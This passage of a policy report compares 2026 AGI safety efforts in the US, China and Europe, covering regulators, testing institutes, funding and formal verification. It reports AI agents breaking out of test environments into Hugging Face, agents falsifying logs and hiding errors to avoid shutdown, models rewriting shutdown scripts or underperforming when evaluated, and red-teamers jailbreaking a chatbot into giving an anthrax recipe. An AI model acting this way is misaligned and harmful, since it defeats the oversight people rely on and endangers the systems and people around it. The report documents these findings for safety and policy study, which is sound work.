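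The centre has produced useful work in 2026. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and began a joint research project with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without exposing it. However, the centre has since stopped publishing its research, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August, weeks after the Kimi K3 results came out.

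The centre is also short of money and stable leadership. AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while the think tank IFP puts it at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST became acting director. The centre's published material gives no staff numbers, but AP calls it "tiny" and reports departures.

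Its independence is also in doubt. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They were to report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who lost his post the following month. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That may happen, but a foreign government deciding whether to rely on the centre's results would have good reason to worry about interference.

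### Dependence on the companies

Neither METR's investigation nor the centre's testing agreements relied on a legal right to enter a company and examine its models. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI's terms as "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested a law requiring this after serious incidents.

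METR wants future investigations to go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address the cause. That could take weeks or months and would expose the training methods that companies guard most closely. OpenAI cut some details of these methods from the August report, even though they concerned the main model involved.

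Independent investigation is also expensive. In six days, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, equal to 4% of the annual budget AP reported for the federal centre. Few outside groups could afford to pay for this much access, and accepting it for free makes them more dependent on the company they are examining.

Safety teams inside AI companies compete with product teams for chips and staff. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, formed to work out how to control systems much more capable than people. The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he then joined Anthropic. Competition for resources may grow, because Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures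 to appear only during tasks that last days, and studying them will take many long and costly runs. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

Defenders of company-led research reply that new dangers are likely to appear first in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work where those models are built. Anthropic has long used this argument to justify building frontier models. The Hugging Face attack partly supports it, since the main model involved was one that OpenAI never meant to release. The argument is a good reason to put safety researchers inside the companies, but it doesn't justify keeping outside investigators away.

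They can also point out that companies share much of what they learn. Anthropic's lens works on open models, and anyone can download the code for its automated researchers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal centre more money and support, according to AP. METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the investigation an excellent precedent. Voluntary access was also quick to arrange. The investigators started work on the day they reached an agreement and published within a month. A legal right to investigate could exist alongside such invitations, and would matter most when a company has something to hide and does not offer one.

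## What China contributes

Chinese safety research depends heavily on the state, whereas American research depends heavily on AI companies and a few large donors. Government-backed institutes do much of the work in China, concentrating on testing models and controlling AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Chinese companies also publish the weights of models that safety researchers in all three regions experiment on. China has few independent organisations like those that investigated the Hugging Face attack, largely because such groups have almost no way to raise money there.

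### Who does the work

Shanghai AI Laboratory is China's most important centre for AGI safety research. It has a dedicated programme on safe and trustworthy AI and accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, according to ChinaTalk. Like the other large state-backed bodies, it has a broader mission, and it builds the InternLM family of models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, which gives the laboratory an unusually direct route from research to official standards.

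CAICT, the institute behind the safety benchmark described earlier, is a think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It also evaluates models. In December 2024, an industry alliance within it persuaded 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to sign voluntary safety commitments. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also government-backed, trains models and brings together the city's technical researchers.

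Tsinghua is the university with the most influence on policy. Chinese academics often advise senior officials, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. One of them, Xue Lan, is an important adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fudan, Tianjin, Zhejiang and Peking universities also publish technical safety research.

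Tsinghua is the hub of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the American and British institutes. It launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name, which means "research network", describes it better. Members include Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. By building a network, the government avoided having to choose among rival institutions. Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and did not appear to be set up to test models itself.

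An official of China's economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs the association, but the exact relationship is unclear. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers, reported in 2025 that the association had no budget or dedicated staff. In October 2026 ChinaTalk still described it as a network of people who worked elsewhere. To test a model jointly, a foreign institute would therefore need to approach a member such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

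The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a separate body, established in September 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* notes that it is not on the association's list of members. However, the association's website names the institute's dean, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among the association's leaders.

Concordia AI is the main organisation outside this system. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, calls it a "social enterprise" in *AI Policy in China*. It tests models, tracks Chinese research and publishes a newsletter, AI Safety in China. Although it is not a state body, it can contribute to standards because it has joined TC260's safety working group.

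### Open models as research material

An open-weight model gives an outsider much of the access that an Anthropic researcher has to Claude. The outsider can also keep an exact copy, so others can repeat an experiment after the developer has moved on to a newer version. Researchers often use Chinese models for this kind of work. For example, Anthropic's study of automated researchers used Alibaba's Qwen, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has built safety monitors from both Qwen and Meta's Llama.

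Some of these models are especially useful for safety research because they are censored. Chinese developers train them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, including facts the models learned from their training data. In January 2026 researchers used such models to test methods of extracting withheld knowledge. These methods could one day help reveal whether a model is hiding something dangerous, such as a flaw it has inserted into a program.

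Researchers usually have to train a model to keep a secret before they can test these methods on it. A method that works on this artificial secret may fail on behaviour that a developer built into a commercial product. Censored models avoid this problem because their developers trained them to withhold information for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Many of the withheld facts are well documented outside China, so researchers can check whether a method has recovered real knowledge or just produced a plausible guess. But because a censored model is following its training rather than pursuing a plan of its own, success with it is weaker evidence that a method would work on a model that actively resists questioning.

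Open weights also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work (Reuters, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, in The Standard). A closed model's safeguards may block an investigator's questions about malicious code because they resemble an attacker's.

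Chinese standard-setters see drawbacks in both closed and open models. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticises closed models because their developers alone design the safety mechanisms, which outsiders cannot easily audit. It objects to open models because users can remove or weaken the mechanisms, and the developer cannot then repair every copy. The first problem mainly affects researchers and the second mainly affects the public, so a country that publishes its best models helps researchers at some risk to the public.

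### Testing many models for the same risks

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to evaluate Chinese and foreign models. The evaluations covered seven areas, including cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. In each area, a "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks the level at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. Some of the models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one.

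Those models are now well over a year old, so the result is a poor guide to current risk, though the method is less dated. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese evaluators had previously done little on strategic deception or on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that the Shanghai team used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Using the same software makes it easier to tell whether two teams disagree about a model or just ran different tests.

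Concordia later built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeatedly applies the same benchmarks to models from 15 leading American and Chinese developers. It covers cyber-attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, a model receives a capability score for what it could do and a safety score for how well it behaves, for example how often it refuses harmful requests. The platform's risk index reflects both, so it can rise either because models have become more capable or because their safeguards have weakened.

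Concordia also identifies a high-risk group of models. A model belongs to this group if no other model scores both higher for capability and lower for safety. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, most of the group were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

The first report also gave the rise in the highest risk index over the previous year:

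| Domain | Rise in the highest index | A finding from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | 31% | The top score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological risks | 38% | Four models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols |
| Chemical risks | 17% | Refusal of harmful requests barely improved |
| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 on an honesty test, and 30% scored below 50 |

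These percentages track the highest index any model had reached so far, which can never fall. They show how much worse the riskiest models had become, but are a poor measure of the average model. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's indices for cyber, biological and chemical risks rose and then fell during the year.

The loss-of-control result is the hardest to interpret. Concordia uses honesty as an early-warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This approach is sensible, but a model can be honest in a short test and still break rules during a long task. It can also recognise that it is being tested, as Anthropic found with Claude.

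In May 2026 AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Companies can reduce misuse by training models to refuse more requests, but this does nothing about a model that causes harm while carrying out a permitted task. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and in August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes in the platform itself, so it can't simply be added to the percentages for 2025, and the first-quarter finding is more useful.

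Outside testers have also found weaknesses in the safeguards of Chinese models. Kimi K3 attempted attacks in the joint American and British evaluation, and in August it got around the restrictions of a British test environment, according to researchers cited by The Standard. Chinese evaluators have reached similar conclusions. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. In Concordia's first report, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks. This agreement matters because a Chinese company could easily dismiss the American result alone as politically motivated.

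### Agents that break the rules

Much recent Chinese research concerns agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from spring 2026, describes several of the studies. Researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Agents that faced a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running, and agents that served a particular client bent the rules in that client's favour. Better reasoning shifted the misbehaviour from deception to open rule-breaking with a justification, but did not reduce it.

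The models often chose to finish the job when they could have stopped. The researchers designed every task so that success required doing harm, so these rates don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

A team at Fudan University developed a way to build such tests automatically. The files, databases and tools in each test are implemented in real code, which keeps them consistent, while a language model writes the dialogue and other changing details. The team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate. If this pattern holds, tests that record only visible mistakes will become less reliable as models improve.

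Other groups work on catching failures. AgentDoG, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, flags an agent's unsafe behaviour and identifies the source of the risk, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory published the monitor in three sizes, along with a benchmark of 500 agent interactions that people had checked. It claims that AgentDoG diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, though newer models have since overtaken both. A system from Tianjin University detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent in containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to block similar failures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage in the team's own tests.

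TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, is developing standards for AI agents. In spring 2026 it published a 90-page report that divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and describes 11 threats to them. It proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The report mostly deals with immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

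Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee warns that models may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It also says that self-improving AI systems could develop in ways people cannot predict or control.

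A box in the document describes models that disabled or rewrote a shutdown script so that they could keep working. Other models noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some, trying to raise their scores, exploited flaws in a test environment to escape it and break into real systems. This description closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI systems, as well as the validity of safety tests.

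TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports, not its own experiments. Published findings have therefore shaped official Chinese guidance through the one-way exchange described earlier, with China as the recipient.

The framework also includes practical measures for agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an appendix recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it is retired. The article compares this to how a company manages employees. These measures would limit the damage from a misbehaving agent, whatever the cause, but only if the agent cannot get around the permission system.

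Framework 3.0 also reflects the breadth of *anquan*. The risks it lists include both content that is illegal in China and foreign export controls that interrupt the supply of chips. A foreign partner could agree with the passages on deception and escape but reject other parts.

### From guidance to binding rule

The framework is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described its predecessor, Framework 2.0, as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. Usually, a framework first identifies the risks. TC260 can then write national standards, most of which are voluntary, and regulators can turn parts of them into rules for particular industries. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration has been slow to issue new binding laws since its rules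 on generative AI, and uses TC260's annual updates to maintain its influence.

Risks can lose priority before they reach national standards. China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms rather than frontier risks, AI Safety in China reported. Agent safety may now go further, because officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for it. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Reuters that the standard would be the world's first of its kind.

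Several instruments already apply to different stages of a model's life. *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an Indian Express interview with technology analyst Poe Zhao, explains the first and fourth instruments in the table.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures for generative AI | 2023 | Binding on companies that serve the public in mainland China | Training data, labelling and algorithms, which regulators may inspect | The Indian Express |
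| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Binding on universities, institutes and companies | Committee review before a project proceeds, with a second expert review for some high-risk projects | AI Safety in China |
| Policy on agents | May 2026 | Government policy with duties for developers | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, including "operational loss of control" | The Standard |
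| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Deception, escape from tests and self-improvement, among many other risks | The Indian Express |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting | Mandatory once adopted | Agent safety | The Standard |

Framework 3.0 asks developers to check safety during training but does not give outside evaluators a right to be present. A standards committee cannot create that right through guidance, and the binding rules do not include it. The interim measures let regulators examine how a company trained a model, but they apply only once the company offers a service to the public. A company that used a powerful model only in-house might therefore avoid these checks, even though the model could still escape during a test.

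The ethics measures apply earlier, and an institution may pay an outside centre to carry out its review. But a review before work starts cannot detect a dangerous ability that emerges halfway through training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside a laboratory, with continuous access to training. No American law requires this either. Zhao sees the main difference between the two models as who gets access and when. China's rules rely on state inspection, and officials would probably be reluctant to give an independent body a permanent place inside a strategically important company.

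China is unlikely to settle these questions soon with one comprehensive AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted proposals, but articles in state media in April 2026 argued that such a law would be premature or too rigid. The government has instead added AI provisions to existing legislation. AI Safety in China reported one such revision, which created no new duties for developers.

### Who pays for safety research

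China has 539 billionaires, worth $2.2 trillion, according to Forbes figures cited by ChinaTalk. One or two of them could pay for a large AI safety field. Chinese billionaires have about a quarter as much wealth as American billionaires, but Chinese charities received only $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, so a shortage of rich people explains little of the difference.

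ChinaTalk puts more weight on the law and on how Chinese donors give. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept supervision, and places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Donors can support schools and hospitals with little political risk, but an organisation that sets its own agenda on a sensitive technology is a less obvious choice. Companies provided 77% of donations in 2023, and 62% of the money went to health and education. Corruption scandals have also made many people distrust charities.

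Foreign money cannot easily make up the shortfall. The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% at home in the years after the law. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety and expects the total to pass $1 billion next year. Very little of this is likely to reach independent Chinese groups, so the gap between the Western and Chinese fields could widen even if Chinese interest grows.

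State funding supports substantial work but influences which questions researchers can pursue. ChinaTalk argues that independent groups in the West could study ideas that seemed eccentric, years before governments took them seriously. A young researcher at a state institute normally has to persuade senior colleagues first, and safety competes with the institute's other tasks. Positions on state-backed bodies such as TC260's working group are also scarce.

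Commercial services are another source of income. Companies must register before they launch an AI product to the public, and more than 6,000 have made the government's approved list, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Some vendors help clients register, while others sell a broader range of safety services. This income can pay for engineers and testing tools, but clients mainly want to satisfy the regulator. It will pay for research on deceptive models only if regulators require tests for deception or clients see a risk to themselves.

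### Indifferent or deeply concerned?

ChinaTalk describes two common views of Chinese attitudes to AI. One is that the country is full of technological optimists and the Party regards warnings about AI as Western paranoia or an attempt to hold China back. The other is that China's leaders have become seriously worried, as their speeches and diplomatic initiatives show.

Supporters of the first view can point to China's response in September 2026, when Amodei called for AI companies to slow frontier development. The foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", as Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Yet the day after his first rebuke, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech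 Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Amodei had also presented AI development as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. The ministry's two statements are compatible, because a government can take a risk seriously while rejecting a remedy that would preserve a rival's lead. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, interprets Beijing's position as a demand for an equal say in setting standards.

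Better evidence of limited concern comes from inside China. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models ranked losing control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also uneven. The association still has no independent staff, and economic growth remains the government's more immediate aim.

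Evidence of growing concern is more recent. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and spoke about controlling AI risks. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Company leaders have also become more open. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's Tang Jie have both publicly discussed AGI and the need for safety evaluation, according to an article from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security.

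Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, gives a more convincing account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He says that in the period before Anthropic's Mythos model, safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but leaders had not made up their minds about it. Since then officials have become more specific about the danger from agents, but they have not shown that they would accept slower development to reduce it. The mandatory standard on agent safety will be a better test of their concern than further speeches. If it requires companies to test for deception and escape before release, and regulators enforce it, Chinese developers will have to make real sacrifices for safety.

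## What Europe contributes

Europe builds few of the most capable models, so it contributes to AGI safety mostly by examining models that others have built. Britain's government laboratory for this work is well staffed but has no legal powers. The European Union can compel companies that sell models in its market to answer questions, but it has published little of what it has learned. Researchers in Britain and the EU are also strong in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof where engineers would normally rely on testing.

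### Britain's testing institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight* calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing the latest models. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the October 2026 budget added £120 million and set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

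Recruitment is still difficult. Below the most senior level, staff earn at most £145,000, and many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports.

Some AISI staff work on defeating models' safeguards. In May 2026 a journalist watched four of them ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI tells the developer what it has found, and the developer tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

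Companies also give AISI access to models that the public cannot use. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and held it back because of its hacking capabilities, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

In April and May, AISI also tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, the same test it later used on Kimi K3. The Star reports that the models could complete the attack much faster than a skilled human hacker.

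If a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attack, its chance of finishing is *p*³², which is 19% if *p* is 0.95 and 72% if *p* is 0.99. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works, and a test of single steps would hardly show the change. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry a failed step and some steps are harder than others.

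The score also depends on how much computing the testers pay for. In July AISI warned that low-budget evaluations can understate a model's cyber skills, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that runs out of computing at step 20 gets the same score as one that lacks the skill to go further. With a larger budget, testers can therefore run more tests and make each one more accurate.

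AISI needs the companies' consent for all of this. The Star reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models, while AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if access varies between companies. AISI has, for example, a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot judge all of its work.

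Anyone can use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, without asking permission. It divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a rule for scoring the answers, so another laboratory can swap in a different model and keep the rest unchanged. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect when it tested models for frontier risks. Two teams using Inspect can still get different results if one gives its model ten times as much compute.

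### Paying for alignment research abroad

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and now has £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, with a second round to follow. The 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI can also provide computing power and advice from its alignment researchers.

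The announcement describes three of the projects in detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour changes if its designers make it forget things.
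- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers might then be able to predict what kind of model a training run will produce, which they mostly cannot do now.

All three projects are North American. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that the fund also chose four researchers in Canada, including Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. Britain therefore contributes here largely by selecting projects, raising money and giving advice, while much of the research happens elsewhere. The field is also small enough that some people hold more than one role. Bengio sits on AISI's advisory board and leads one of the organisations it funds, although outside reviewers assessed the full proposals.

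OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute. A fund that relies on AI companies might hesitate to support research that embarrasses them. The three projects described are mostly about new methods and theory, so they provide little evidence of whether this fund does.

### The EU's legal powers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand technical documents from these companies, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*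 (2026), these risks include loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the law. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to document how they will assess and limit severe risks, report to the AI Office on each of their most advanced models, use outside evaluators and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes.

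A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Bengio is also a member. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

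### What a legal duty adds

When access is voluntary, outsiders learn most about the companies that are most willing to be examined. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, for example, but the AI Office can require information from both. It can ask every company the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare, and it can fine a company for a misleading reply. It also does not need to stay on good terms with the companies, whereas METR admitted that worry about future invitations had influenced how it drafted parts of its report on the Hugging Face attack.

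The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

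In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the leading companies had replied and that the office was analysing the answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, as the law requires, incidents in which agents escaped from tests. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press.

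On 6 November the office therefore sent the two companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Uuk reports that the office also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions go beyond METR's investigation, which covered one attack and did not judge OpenAI's fixes.

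So far the legal duty has produced incident reports and private replies. It has not led to a public finding about a model's safety that voluntary access had missed, though four months is a short time for a regulator. The Commission can still open a formal investigation or evaluate a model itself.

A company also cannot report incidents it does not know about. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic identified three break-ins by its models only when it reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs. A reporting duty would not have revealed those break-ins before the review, although the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to look for them.

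Regulators also need a way to check what companies tell them. In an open letter covered by Uuk, three European civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding requirements rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The AI Office has one source of information that companies don't control. Engineers and contractors can anonymously send it reports and answer follow-up questions, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

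The most serious doubt about the Act is whether it covers models that companies are still testing. It largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think it did not apply to the summer's incidents. A Commission official told journalists that it applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. If the companies won, the AI Office would have the least power over models still in testing. These may be the models it most needs to oversee, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

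### Proving that a system is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. The proof covers every case the specification describes, not just the cases somebody has tested.

Suppose a very small neural network sets the speed of a pump, *y*, from one sensor reading, *x*, which lies between −1 and 1:

y = max(0, 2x) + max(0, −x)

The specification is that the speed must never exceed 2. Even a million tests would leave some readings unchecked, but a proof needs only two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the second term is zero and *y* equals 2*x*, which is at most 2. If *x* is negative, the first term is zero and *y* equals −*x*, which is at most 1. The network therefore meets the specification for every possible reading.

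Each "max" term is either on or off, like a unit in a larger neural network. Every extra unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification software can rule out many cases without examining each one, but a large language model has millions of units.

Setting a limit on each term separately is quicker. In the pump example, the first term is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the speed is at most 3. This limit is correct but too weak to prove the specification. In a network with many layers, such slack tends to build up until the result is useless.

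Language models also lack a suitable specification. "The speed must never exceed 2" is easy to write in mathematics, but nobody has a precise definition of "never deceives its user" that covers every conversation. Without one, there is no definite property to prove, even with unlimited computing power.

Verification has worked much better on ordinary software. The core of the seL4 operating system, which its developers have formally verified, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. But Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the effort of writing proofs has historically scaled badly with system size.

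A newer approach is to have AI search for the proof. For example, if a controller halves a machine's error at every step, the square of the error falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, so the error must shrink towards zero. The squared error serves as a certificate, a quantity whose steady fall proves that the machine will settle. For a complicated system, a certificate is hard to find but much easier to check. A neural network can search for one and a small trusted program can check it, so nobody needs to trust the network.

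Several European groups helped develop this idea. In 2021, Abate and colleagues trained neural networks to produce such certificates. Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, including Thomas Henzinger and Krishnendu Chatterjee, have worked on guarantees for systems that behave partly at random. In France, Xavier Leroy built a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and proved that it translates correctly. Other countries have contributed too. Australian researchers verified seL4, and the American defence agency DARPA paid for the helicopter tests.

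### A British programme changes course

Britain's largest investment in these methods is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees in fields where mistakes are dangerous, and to build agreement that such AI should always operate behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. It has since changed course, and Nora Ammann now directs it.

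| | Original plan, early 2024 | Plan in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that advanced AI can operate under mathematical guarantees | Use AI to make modelling and verification far faster and wider in scope |
| Wider goal | International agreement on gatekeepers | Software and infrastructure that can better withstand attack and failure |
| £18 million | Fine-tuning of AI models | Tools for writing, storing and checking proofs |
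| First applications | Business and safety-critical uses | Cybersecurity |

Ammann gives two reasons: AI had advanced faster than expected, and an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA (2025) had already said in an interview that it expected many of the capabilities it planned to fund to arrive anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the machine-learning strand as cancelled. The programme ends in late 2027, and as of May it had allocated all its money for tools but not all its money for applications.

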